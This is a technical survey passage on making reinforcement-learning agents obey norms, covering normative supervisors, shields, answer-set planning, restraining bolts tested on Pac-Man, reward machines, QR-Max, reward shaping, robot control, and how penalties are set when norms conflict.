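Shields and masks have no answer when every action breaks a norm. The normative supervisor, which Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced in 2021, is a filter with a fallback for this case. It uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which a rule applies unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. At each step, the supervisor does the following:

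1. It translates the current state into facts, such as "a scared ghost is one square to the north".
2. A theorem prover derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the trained agent takes the remaining one with the highest Q-value.
4. If no action remains, the supervisor gives each action a score, the number of rules that apply minus the number that the action defeats. The agent chooses among the actions with the highest score.

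Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested the supervisor on a Pac-Man agent that had learned to hunt ghosts. Under the "vegan" norm, the number of ghosts it ate fell from 1.74 to 0.043 per game. They proved that Pac-Man is forced to break this norm only when two ghosts trap it in a passage or one ghost blocks the way out of a dead end. They then added a contrary-to-duty obligation requiring Pac-Man to stand still if it eats a ghost. In a trap recorded from an earlier game, the supervisor then recommended only standing still. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and scoring the actions in a trap took 45.6 milliseconds.

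The supervisor checks only the next action, so it cannot keep the agent out of traps. The agent also learned its policy without the norm, so it keeps heading for squares it may no longer enter. When Neufeld and colleagues also banned the squares with power pellets, which make the ghosts edible, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, compared with about 91% under the vegan norm alone. It sometimes stood still because its top-ranked move was forbidden and stopping ranked second.

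### Counting violations and computing the filter in advance

Training with the norm can prevent such problems. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* used the supervisor's verdicts as a second reward, −1 if an action breaks any norm and 0 otherwise. This reward took priority over the agent's main task, so the size of the penalty didn't matter. But the pacifist merchant still fights in dangerous squares, because it receives −1 there whether it fights or unloads.

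Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, solved this by also counting how many norms each action breaks. The agent narrows down its options in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest expected return from the second reward.
2. Among these, it keeps those that break the fewest norms on the current step.
3. Among these, it takes the one that is best for its main task.

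The merchant now unloads when attacked. On a map with four dangerous areas, it also entered one it could have avoided, because the detour would have led through two others.

However, the count only breaks ties. The first stage counts steps on which the agent breaks at least one norm, so breaking three norms on one step counts the same as breaking one. If unloading kept the merchant in danger one step longer than fighting, the first stage would eliminate unloading, and the contrary-to-duty obligation would again have no effect.

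Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld computes all the answers in advance. An algorithm runs the prover once for every pairing of an action with a combination of the labels that appear in the norms, and stores the number of violations. For the merchant, building this filter took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 episodes then took about 21 milliseconds instead of 4,542, a reduction of 99.5%. At this rate, the time saved exceeds the time spent building the filter after about 330 episodes.

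The filter checks only the current labels and the chosen action, and the logic has no temporal operators. Neufeld states that the supervisor cannot accommodate temporal obligations. An engineer can partly get around this by supplying the memory from outside. In the 2022 study, Neufeld and colleagues did this by hand, adding "persistent facts" that recorded whether Pac-Man had already eaten a ghost. If it had, it was permitted to eat more. The stored bits of a past-time formula could serve as additional labels in the same way, which would make "Never leave while owing a tool" a rule about the present.

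But each extra stored bit doubles the size of the filter. With five labels and five actions, the algorithm runs the prover 160 times. Ten stored bits raise this to 163,840 runs, which take about three minutes at 1.1 milliseconds each. Twenty bits raise it to about 168 million runs, which take about two days. Running the prover during training avoids the large table but brings back the delay at every step. Either way, a learner that is meant to plan around the norm needs the bits in its own state.

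### Planning a way out

The supervisor's other weakness is that it does not look ahead. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, address this for cases where a new norm appears after the agent has finished training. They use answer-set programming (ASP), in which an engineer describes a problem with facts and rules, and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them. The program can also contain weak constraints, which a solution may violate for a penalty. Adam and Eiter cite *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) as evidence that ASP can handle contrary-to-duty obligations.

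Their example is a gardener who crosses a grid to reach a target and must now avoid killing plants and frogs. Plants stay where they are, but frogs move unpredictably. The program contains the possible moves and their effects, and the solver searches for a policy π′ with the smallest worst-case penalty:

max over σ of Σ p(Φ, s_t′, t′), summed over all later times t′

Here σ is any run that can occur under π′, and p is the penalty for violating the norm Φ in state s_t′. If several policies have the same worst case, the solver prefers the one closest to the agent's learned ranking of actions. Because only the worst case matters, a small chance of killing a frog counts as much as being certain to kill it.

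Planning against every possible behaviour of the environment is computationally hard, so the solver plans only k steps ahead and can replan after each step. In one of Adam and Eiter's examples, planning two steps ahead protects the frog, but the gardener may never reach the target. Adam and Eiter report that the method is fast enough for some real-time settings and recommend it as a temporary measure until the agent can be retrained.

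The method treats every norm as a maintenance norm that the agent must obey at all times. This is narrower than a maintenance obligation with a trigger and a deadline, and it leaves out achievement obligations. An engineer could again carry a fact such as *owing* from step to step and forbid leaving while it is true. But if the tool rack is more than k steps away, the planner can stop the agent from leaving and still never find a plan to return the tool.

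*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (2025) applies answer-set programming to neural-network agents and combines logic-based planning with norm-guided training. It aims to teach these agents norms "on the fly". Training matters because an agent that is only corrected keeps its old policy and depends on the planner whenever the norm applies.

### Which method for which norm

| Method | Memory | Model of the environment | Guarantee | If every action breaks a norm |
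|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | The learner needs every monitor's state | None | None during training; afterwards only if the penalties are large enough and learning succeeds | The agent weighs the penalties |
| Shield | Up to doubly exponential in the formula | A coarse one that covers all possible behaviour | No violations if the model is correct | No shield exists from that state |
| Pure-past mask | Up to singly exponential in the formulas; the learner needs it only for optimality | None, but the engineer must foresee dead ends | No action that the formulas forbid | The agent has no permitted action |
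| Supervisor | None for the past, unless the engineer adds it | Rules that link actions to violations | No forbidden action on the current step if another is available | The agent takes a "lesser evil" |
| Policy fix | None in the learned policy; the planner carries facts forward | Rules for how the state can change | Smallest worst-case penalty over the next k steps | The planner minimises the total penalty |

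A mask is the right choice if a violation must never occur and the agent can always avoid it. If the engineer can tell from the rules that the agent can always avoid a violation, as with serving alcohol to minors, a handwritten mask is enough. If the agent must plan several steps ahead to avoid a violation and a reliable abstraction is available, computing a shield is safer.

Penalties are the better choice if norms can conflict or if the agent may have to break one. On the map where the only road to the market crosses a dangerous square, a mask that forbids the square also prevents the agent from reaching the market before sunset, however important that duty is. With penalties, the engineer can decide which norm the agent should break.

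Penalties and action masks can also be combined, and a contrary-to-duty obligation does not always need a penalty. The pacifist merchant may have to enter a dangerous square, so the norm against entering one needs a penalty. But once bandits attack, the merchant can always unload its goods, so a mask can forbid fighting and trying to escape. The engineer then doesn't have to find a penalty large enough to make the merchant give up its goods.

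## Training on the enlarged state: neural networks and shared experience

A Q-table has a separate row for every enlarged state, so what the agent learns while it owes a hammer does not update the row in which it owes a saw. An engineer can replace the table with a neural network, which carries estimates over from familiar situations to new ones, or use the known structure of the monitors to update many rows from each step of experience.

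### From a table to a network

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a list of numbers describing the state and returns an estimated Q-value for each action. After action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes the same target as Q-learning, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimate for (s, a) closer to it. All states share these weights, so a correction for one state also changes the estimates for others, which helps if the states are alike in the ways that matter but does harm otherwise. The agent also stores recent experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to learn from in order. Unlike Q-learning with a table, DQN is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy.

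Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability for each action. The algorithm estimates the advantage A of an action, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.5 gains nothing from rising above 0.6 in one update. This keeps a few lucky games from overturning the whole policy.

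### The Pac-Man experiments

Neufeld and colleagues used both algorithms in their 2026 study. Their Pac-Man maze has 5 × 18 squares, 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. On each turn, Pac-Man moves in one of four directions or stops, and loses 1 point either way. Eating a food pellet earns 10 points, and eating all of them wins the game and earns another 500. Colliding with a ghost ends the game in a loss and deducts 500 points, unless a power pellet has just made the ghosts edible. Eating an edible ghost earns 200 points.

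The highest possible score is 1,795. Eating both ghosts twice accounts for 800 of this, so a Pac-Man that eats no ghosts can score at most 995.

A Q-table would be too large here even without norms, because each of the 55 pellets may be present or missing, which gives 2⁵⁵ combinations, or about 36 quadrillion. The monitors multiply the number of states by four at most, so the experiments test a very small memory in a very large environment.

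Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms into six norm bases, which are sets of norms that apply together:

- *Vegan*: eat no ghosts.
- *Vegetarian*: eat no ghosts, except that blue ones are permitted.
- *Hungry*: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- *HungryVegan*: both the hungry and the vegan norm, which conflict. The hungry norm has priority.
- *HungryVegetarian*: the hungry norm and the vegetarian norms. Eating a blue ghost in time satisfies all of them.
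- *HungryPenaltyVegan*: the conflicting pair, plus a contrary-to-duty obligation to give up a turn after eating a ghost.

The hungry norm is the hardest to learn. It requires Pac-Man to find a power pellet and catch a ghost before reaching 100 points, which takes about a dozen food pellets. If Pac-Man fails, the penalty comes many steps after the decisions that caused it.

The networks received 83 features of the game, such as the score and the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food, along with the one-hot state of each monitor. Training lasted between 2.5 and 20 million steps, depending on the norm base, and 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. After searching for suitable penalties, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 policies from scratch for each setting and tested each policy in 10,000 games.

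| Norm base | Learner | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | vegan 3.71, hungry 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| | PPO | vegan 3.64, hungry 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | vegan 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| | PPO | vegan 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | vegetarian 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| | PPO | vegetarian 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | hungry 0.12 | 82% | 1,438 |
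| | PPO | hungry 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | hungry 0.41, vegan 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| | PPO | hungry 0.04, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | hungry 0.17, vegetarian 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| | PPO | hungry 0.05, vegetarian 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | hungry 0.12, vegan 0.86, penalty 0 | 77% | 856 |
| | PPO | hungry 0.03, vegan 1.10, penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

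Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man went from eating about 3.7 ghosts per game to one ghost every 110 games with DQN and one every 210 with PPO. It still won about nine games in ten. Its score fell by more than 600 points, but most of that loss is unavoidable when Pac-Man doesn't eat ghosts.

In the vegetarian results, PPO had fewer violations than DQN, but its policies ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN, and so gave up most of what the permission allowed. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the choice of features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. If so, PPO may have done best by largely ignoring the permission.

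The contrary-to-duty obligation to stop after eating worked well. Without norms, Pac-Man stopped after about 7% of its meals. Under HungryPenaltyVegan, it stopped after more than 99% of them with the PPO policies and after all of them with the DQN policies.

### Where DQN failed

The best outcome under HungryVegan is to eat exactly one ghost per game, by the deadline. PPO came close, missing the deadline in about 4% of games and eating 1.03 ghosts on average. DQN broke the hungry norm, which has priority, in about 41% of games and won only 18% of all games.

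Pac-Man ate a ghost in roughly 9% of the DQN games and reached 100 points without eating one in 41%. In the remaining half or so, it broke neither norm, which is possible only if the game ended before it reached 100 points. Pac-Man can therefore avoid the conflict between the norms by losing early or never scoring.

If the penalties are large enough, losing early is the best policy. Ignoring discounting, an early loss scores about −500 points. A perfect game scores 995 minus the hungry penalty if Pac-Man eats no ghosts, and 1,195 minus the vegan penalty if he eats one. Losing early therefore scores higher than both when the hungry penalty exceeds about 1,500 and the vegan penalty exceeds about 1,700. But PPO learned a much better policy with the same penalties, so DQN probably got stuck on a worse one.

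One possible reason is that DQN passes a delayed penalty back one step at a time, whereas PPO evaluates an action by what happens over many later steps. Another is that Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties for this norm base by training PPO agents. But they did the same for HungryPenaltyVegan, where DQN missed the deadline in only 12% of games.

### Learning from images

In a second set of experiments, DQN had to learn from images of the screen. Neufeld and colleagues converted each image to greyscale, shrank it to a third of its height and width, and stacked two consecutive frames to show which way the ghosts were moving. Three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, turned the frames into features. The program added the monitor states to these features and passed the result through two more layers.

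These agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game under the vegan norm, fewer than the agents given hand-made features did. Under the vegetarian norms they committed 0.10 violations per game, about twice as many as the agents with features, because edible ghosts turn pale and the two colours become hard to distinguish. Under the hungry norm they missed the deadline in 14% of games and won only 65%, although their best policy matched those trained on features.

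Training failed on all three norm bases that combine the hungry norm with others. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay in the penalty for not eating a ghost. The agent receives the vegan penalty as soon as it eats a ghost, but the penalty for not eating one comes only at 100 points, and the network did not learn to connect it to the earlier behavior. They give no figures for these runs. The network's inputs included the monitor's state throughout, so adding the right memory to the state does not by itself ensure that the agent learns from a late penalty.

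### Comparison with other methods

Neufeld and colleagues compared their results with published figures for *OFTEN-DEEPRL* and for Adam and Eiter's planning method, called policy fixes. Under the vegan norm, agents with restraining bolts committed 0.005 to 0.009 violations per game, compared with 0.06 for OFTEN-DEEPRL and 0.19 for policy fixes, and their scores were similar or higher.

Under the vegetarian norms, the results were mixed. OFTEN-DEEPRL averaged 0.03 violations per game and a score of 1,139. PPO with a restraining bolt committed slightly fewer violations but scored only 963, and DQN scored 1,214 but committed 0.053 violations. Policy fixes had the lowest score, 900, with 0.05 violations.

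Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents also had more training steps than the others, but do not say how many the others had. They point out that each training step takes much longer for the planning methods, which also need an abstract model of the game, whereas a restraining bolt needs only the violation specifications.

The comparison covers only the vegan and vegetarian norms, because the developers of the other methods had modelled only these. Both can be judged from the current step, so the comparison does not test any norm that depends on history.

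### Using one step of experience for every monitor state

A network may or may not carry over what it has learned from one monitor state to another. An engineer who knows the monitors can do this exactly. The method uses a reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simple version by five parts:

- a set U of machine states;
- an initial state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, in which the episode ends;
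- a function δ_u, which gives the next machine state for each state and set of labels;
- a function δ_r, which gives the reward for each state and set of labels.

In their main example, the machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the episode ends with no reward.

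A monitor that resets after each violation is a simple reward machine with no terminal states. The one for the workshop needs only *clear* and *owing*:

| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* | borrow | *owing* | 0 |
| *owing* | return | *clear* | 0 |
| *owing* | exit | *clear* | −20 |

With any other labels, the machine stays where it is and outputs 0.

Now suppose an agent without a tool leaves through the exit and earns 10. Ordinary Q-learning corrects one entry, the value of leaving in (exit, *clear*). But the agent also knows that the label was *exit*, and can look up what the monitor would have done with this label in its other state. With a learning rate of 0.1 and initial estimates of 0, a single step then gives two updates:

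| Monitor state | Next monitor state | Reward | Estimate for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* (what happened) | *clear* | 10 | 0 → 1 |
| *owing* (what would have happened) | *clear* | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 → −1 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues call the second row a counterfactual experience. In general, after a step from s to s′ with action a, the algorithm goes through every machine state u and trains on

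(s, u), a, δ_r(u, L), (s′, δ_u(u, L))

where L stands for the labels of that step, adding the environment's own reward if there is one. This takes two extra lines of code in Q-learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that the result still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The agent in the example has learned the penalty for leaving with a tool without ever doing so. An agent normally has to violate a norm to learn the penalty, and counterfactual experience makes some of those violations unnecessary. It works when the same visible step is harmless after one history and a violation after another. It doesn't help with the vegan norm, because eating a ghost violates that norm whatever came before, so the agent has to eat one to learn the penalty.

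The method assumes that the monitor's state doesn't affect what happens next in the environment. If a heavy borrowed tool slows the agent down, and the environment state doesn't include this, then steps recorded without the tool give wrong predictions for *owing*.

With ten tools there are 1,024 combinations of monitor states, so each real step produces 1,024 updates. In the earlier example, with 1,000 environment states and five actions, visiting every table entry 100 times required 512 million steps. With counterfactual experience, 500,000 real steps are enough, but the computer still performs 512 million updates. This is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot, but not when a fast simulator can supply it easily.

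Many of these updates may also concern impossible situations. When a fire alarm starts ten duties at once, only two of the 1,024 combinations of duties ever occur. The extra updates are harmless in a table, but in a network they fill the replay memory with situations the agent will never meet. An engineer should therefore generate experience only for combinations that have come up.

Counterfactual experience requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from steps its current policy didn't choose. Q-learning and DQN qualify, but PPO, which performed best on HungryVegan, does not, so it can't use the method directly. Neufeld and colleagues did not use the method with DQN either. They expect methods built for reward machines to need significant adaptation for norms, but the change looks small for counterfactual experience, since a monitor with a reset still has exactly one next state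 and one penalty for each set of labels.

### Learning the environment once

QR-Max, which Trapasso and colleagues published in December 2025, shares experience by keeping separate records of the environment and the memory. It works in four steps:

1. Every combination of environment state s, memory state q and action a starts with the highest value that is theoretically possible, R_max/(1 − γ). Untried actions therefore look attractive.
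2. The agent takes the action with the highest value and observes s′ and q′. It files the move from s to s′ under (s, a), ignoring the memory, and the move from q to q′ under (q, s′), ignoring the action.
3. After 39 trials of an action in an environment state, the algorithm treats the outcome as known in all memory states at once. For a deterministic memory, one observation of each pair (q, s′) is enough.
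4. Each time something new becomes known, the algorithm recalculates the values by dynamic programming.

Trapasso and colleagues proved a guarantee of the type called "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which the agent's policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε is at most of the order of

(HU/p) log(U/δ), where U = |S||A|m_E + |S||Q|m_Q

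H is the number of future steps that matter, and p is a lower bound on the chance of meeting something unknown within those steps whenever the policy is not yet good enough. Both depend on ε, γ and R_max, but not on the number of states. Only U, the number of observations needed before everything is known, depends on the size of the problem.

On a 15 × 15 grid with four actions and eight memory states, U is 225 × 4 × 39 + 225 × 8 = 36,900. R-Max, which learns each combination separately, needs 225 × 4 × 8 × 39 = 280,800 observations, or 7.6 times as many. The experiments agree fairly well with this ratio. The table gives the average number of training steps before the agent's policy performed as well as the optimal one:

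| Task on the 15 × 15 map | Q-learning | R-Max | QR-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 501,559 | 201,731 | 98,663 |
| Visit four places in order, collect mail and coffee, deliver both | 5,471,046 | 1,581,301 | 159,597 |

The second task requires much more memory. Q-learning took about eleven times as long on it as on the first task, and R-Max about eight times as long, but QR-Max took only 1.6 times as long. This is the best evidence so far that sharing experience can limit the extra time a larger memory requires, though eight memory states are still very few.

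Across the tests, R-Max needed about 1.6 to 11 times as many steps as QR-Max, mostly less than the factor of 10 to 100 in the paper's summary. QR-Max had its largest advantage over Q-learning for reward machines, which is the same as counterfactual experience when the agent uses a table. On a map with a nearby coffee machine worth 1 point and a distant one worth 1,000, Q-learning for reward machines needed 9.9 million steps and QR-Max about 20,000. The Q-learning agent kept returning to the nearer machine, and sharing experience between memory states does not help an agent that doesn't explore far enough to get the experience it needs.

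The standard version of QR-Max learns how the memory behaves by observation. This is unnecessary for norms, because the engineer has written the monitors and can supply them in advance. The term |S||Q|m_Q then disappears, and the number of observations no longer depends on the number of norms. With 1,000 environment states, five actions and 100 trials of each action in each state, 500,000 observations are enough whether there are two norms or twenty. Trapasso and colleagues tested a variant that receives the machine in advance, and it needed the fewest steps of all the algorithms on every map.

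But the planning in step 4 still covers every enlarged state, so the state explosion now increases the computation required rather than the experience the agent needs. With ten tools, one pass over the table updates 5.12 million values, and the algorithm may have to start a new round of passes up to 5,000 times, once for each pair of environment state and action. With twenty tools, each pass covers more than five billion values.

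The guarantee also assumes that no reward is negative, but penalties are negative rewards. An engineer can make every reward positive by adding a constant at each step, but must then add the same constant for the steps after the episode ends. Otherwise the agent gets more reward for a longer run and has a reason to idle again.

Bucket-QR-Max, a version for continuous states, groups similar states and treats each group as one state. On small test problems, it came close to the best policy after about 50 episodes, while DQN needed more than 500. Its guarantee holds only if the states in each group are close together and behave alike.

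### Moving a delayed penalty forward

Neufeld and colleagues suggest potential-based reward shaping as a remedy for the late hungry penalty. The engineer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Each state's potential is added to the sum of shaping rewards when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last states' potentials remain. The first is the same for all policies, and the last must be 0 when an episode ends.

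In the workshop, the potential can act like a deposit. Let Φ be −20 in *owing* and 0 in *clear*, with no discounting:

| What the agent does | Reward without shaping | Shaping | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows the tool | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Makes the detour, returns the tool and leaves | 8 | +20 | 28 |
| Leaves with the tool | −10 | +20 | 10 |

The agent loses 20 points of reward when it borrows the tool and gets them back when the duty ends. A run with a return still earns 8 in total, and a run without one still earns −10, but the agent now gets feedback as soon as it takes on the duty and as soon as it returns the tool.

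For the hungry norm with a penalty of r, the potential would be −r until Pac-Man eats a ghost and 0 afterwards. Eating a ghost would then add r to the reward on the same step that the vegan norm subtracts its penalty. The network could compare the two directly, without having to link a penalty to a choice made a dozen pellets earlier. Nobody has published a test of this for restraining bolts.

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials automatically. Their method treats the reward machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any labels, and bases each state's potential on the best total reward obtainable from there. A monitor for a norm produces only penalties, and an agent that can choose its labels can always avoid them, so the best total is 0 in every state. All potentials are therefore 0 and the shaping has no effect, so the engineer has to choose the potentials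 by hand.

Resets cause a further difficulty that Neufeld and colleagues do not state explicitly but that follows from the formula. The potentials cancel only if each step begins with the potential at which the previous one ended. This can fail when a monitor reaches *breached* and then jumps to *clear*. Suppose *breached* also has a potential of −20 and the program calculates the shaping before the reset. The agent then never gets back the 20 deducted earlier, so a violation lowers its total reward by 40 instead of 20. If *breached* had a higher potential than *clear*, the agent would receive a bonus for every violation. To avoid both errors, the program has to calculate the shaping from the monitor's state after the reset.

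No single deposit size is right for maintenance obligations, because the monitor stays in *bound* after a violation and the agent may break the norm any number of times before the duty ends. These norms need less shaping, though, because the penalty arrives on the same step as the forbidden conduct.

If Pac-Man dies before reaching 100 points, the run ends with the hungry norm unbroken, so the program has to refund the deposit. Withholding the refund would make an early death count as a violation. This might be an improvement, since it would close the loophole that the DQN policies appear to have used, but it would change the norm.

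A learned reward can also give the agent earlier feedback. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton only to rank whole runs, for example by how many subtasks the agent has completed and how far it is from the next one, and then learns a reward function that agrees with the rankings. The paper reports better policies than with reward machines on multi-stage tasks. If norms conflict, the engineer would still have to decide whether a run with one ghost eaten ranks above a run with a missed deadline.

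### Continuous control and a robot arm

All the tests so far took place in mazes and grids with a handful of actions. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, combined automata with continuous movement. Their algorithm, ACQL, translates a temporal formula into an automaton. Each automaton state specifies the places the robot should try to reach next and a condition it must not violate in the meantime. The condition can change when the automaton changes state, so what counts as unsafe may depend on history.

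ACQL trains two networks. One estimates future reward. The other estimates Q^c, the smallest safety margin that will occur from now on, where a negative margin means a violation. Its training target is

γ_c min{ c, Q^c(s′, a′) } + (1 − γ_c) c

where c is the margin now, a′ is the action that the policy would choose next, and γ_c rises towards 1 during training. If the margin is 0.5 now but will later fall to −0.2, the target approaches −0.2. The robot takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive Q^c. This works like a shield that the agent learns from experience. It needs no model of the environment, but the robot has to enter forbidden areas during training to learn where they are, and the filter is only as reliable as the network.

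Manganaris and colleagues also used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the place the robot reached had been its goal. They tested the algorithm in simulation on a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant", with 5 million steps of training and five repetitions. The table shows how often the robots completed two of the tasks without a violation:

| Task | Robot | ACQL | Separate policy for each goal | Counterfactual experience with shaping |
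|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and always avoid one area | Point | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| | Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| | Ant | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid an area until the first goal, then reach a second | Point | 60% | 0% | 2.5% |
| | Quadcopter | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | Ant | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

The second task resembles a maintenance obligation whose deadline is reaching the first goal. The 60% result for the moving point has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points, as three perfect repetitions and two complete failures would give. When results vary this much, it is necessary to train several times and check each run.

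Counterfactual experience with shaping exceeded a 4% success rate in only one of the fifteen combinations of robot and task, when the moving point had to visit two goals in any order. Manganaris and colleagues explain that an agent without explicit goals rarely reaches even the first goal in these environments. When they removed hindsight replay from ACQL, its success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The main obstacle was finding any reward at all, and reusing experience across machine states doesn't help with that.

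They then trained a policy to move a robot arm to three points in a storage cabinet, in a fixed order, without touching the walls or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they also ran it on a real arm. The simulation matched the real cabinet exactly, and the paper gives no success rate for the real arm. In this test, the requirement to reach the points in order depends on history, but the safety rule against touching the walls or table does not.

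ACQL also treats a violation as final, which suits collisions better than norms. After an unavoidable violation, the smallest margin is negative whatever the robot does, so no action passes the filter and a contrary-to-duty obligation has no effect. A second Q-function that adds up violations would still distinguish one violation from three. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns such a function, estimating the expected number of violations for each action alongside the expected reward.

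A brief search found no experiments from 2026 that train robots or self-driving cars on explicit, history-dependent norms. Neufeld and colleagues name autonomous driving, which involves more norms, as a goal for future work.

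## Setting the penalties when norms conflict

When an agent cannot obey two norms at once, it breaks the one that leaves it with more reward after penalties, so the penalties help determine which norm it breaks. Setting them by hand is difficult because the agent's choice also depends on the other rewards it gains or loses by breaking each norm.

### Paying to suspend a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave each norm a weight and let the agent suspend a norm at any time step for a penalty based on that weight. Their example is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. It has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt the person on the phone (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and let no human come to harm (40,000).

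The person keeps making messes, so the robot can't keep the rooms clean all the time. The probability of obeying every norm is therefore zero whatever the robot does, and a planner that maximised this probability would rate all policies as equally good. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead have the robot choose "keep" or "suspend" for each norm at every step, along with its ordinary action. If it suspends a norm, the norm's automaton ignores that step and stays in its current state, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost:

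Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

With γ = 0.99, the main choices in three of the test scenarios cost:

| Situation | Choice | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait | 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | Leave it for one step | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 |
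| | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, and a person on the phone whom the robot can warn | Warn the person and leave the glass for good | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |

The robot chose the option with the lower total penalty each time. In the last scenario, leaving a room dirty forever accounts for 100 of the 103.96 penalty at this discount factor. At γ = 0.995 it would account for 200, and the robot should vacuum up the glass instead. The discount factor can therefore change the robot's decision even if the weights stay the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether later violations should count for less.

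Suspension also lets the robot escape duties that begin with a trigger. If someone warns the robot to keep away and it suspends the norm on that one step, the automaton never reads the warning, and the robot can stay near for the next hundred steps without further penalty. The robot can even suspend that step retroactively, because the algorithm reconsiders at every step which earlier steps to count as suspended. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the four vacuum-cleaning norms apply separately at each step.

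The method needs a complete model of the environment, and the time and memory it uses grow exponentially with the number of norms. The automata multiply the number of states, as monitors do, and each norm's choice between "keep" and "suspend" doubles the number of actions. With ten norms, five ordinary actions become 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120. Normative restraining bolts avoid this growth in actions because their monitors reset automatically after a violation.

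### One objective for each norm

In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues replace the trial and error of the 2024 merchant study with a calculation. The engineer ranks the norms, and an algorithm works out penalties that enforce the ranking. The result is called an ordered normative restraining bolt.

The first step is to separate the norms from the main task. Each norm gets its own reward, which is −1 whenever the agent breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. The agent learns one Q-function Qᵢ for each norm and another, Q, for the main task. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

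Q(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N Q_N(s, a)

where rᵢ is the penalty for norm i. The rewards add up to the same total as before, but the agent now has a separate estimate of how often it will break each norm.

If the norms never conflict, a single policy is best for all of them. Neufeld and colleagues call this policy "maximally compliant" and prove that it exists whenever every enlarged state offers at least one action that is optimal for every norm. It minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm, which doesn't always minimise the actual number. At γ = 0.9, one violation after ten steps counts as 0.35, while two violations after twenty steps count as 0.24 in total, so a policy that breaks the norm twice later scores better than one that breaks it once sooner.

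If norms conflict, the engineer ranks them in strict order, with the main task last. The definition starts with all policies and keeps those with the fewest discounted violations of the top norm. Among these, it keeps those with the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on down the list. This is called a lexicographic ordering. A policy that satisfies the definition always exists.

### Finding the smallest sufficient penalties

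The algorithm has to find penalties that make this policy the best one for an ordinary learner. It first finds the policies that are optimal under at least one choice of penalties, using convex hull value iteration, a method from *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008).

Their introductory example is a guinea pig that can run to one of four places in a maze. The first holds one unit of hay, the second one unit of carrot, the third 0.6 of each, and the fourth 0.7 of hay and 0.4 of carrot. A guinea pig that mainly likes hay should choose the first place, one that mainly likes carrot the second, and one with balanced tastes the third. No guinea pig should choose the fourth, because for any mixture of tastes one of the other places is better. The first three places are the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all four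 points, and the fourth lies inside it.

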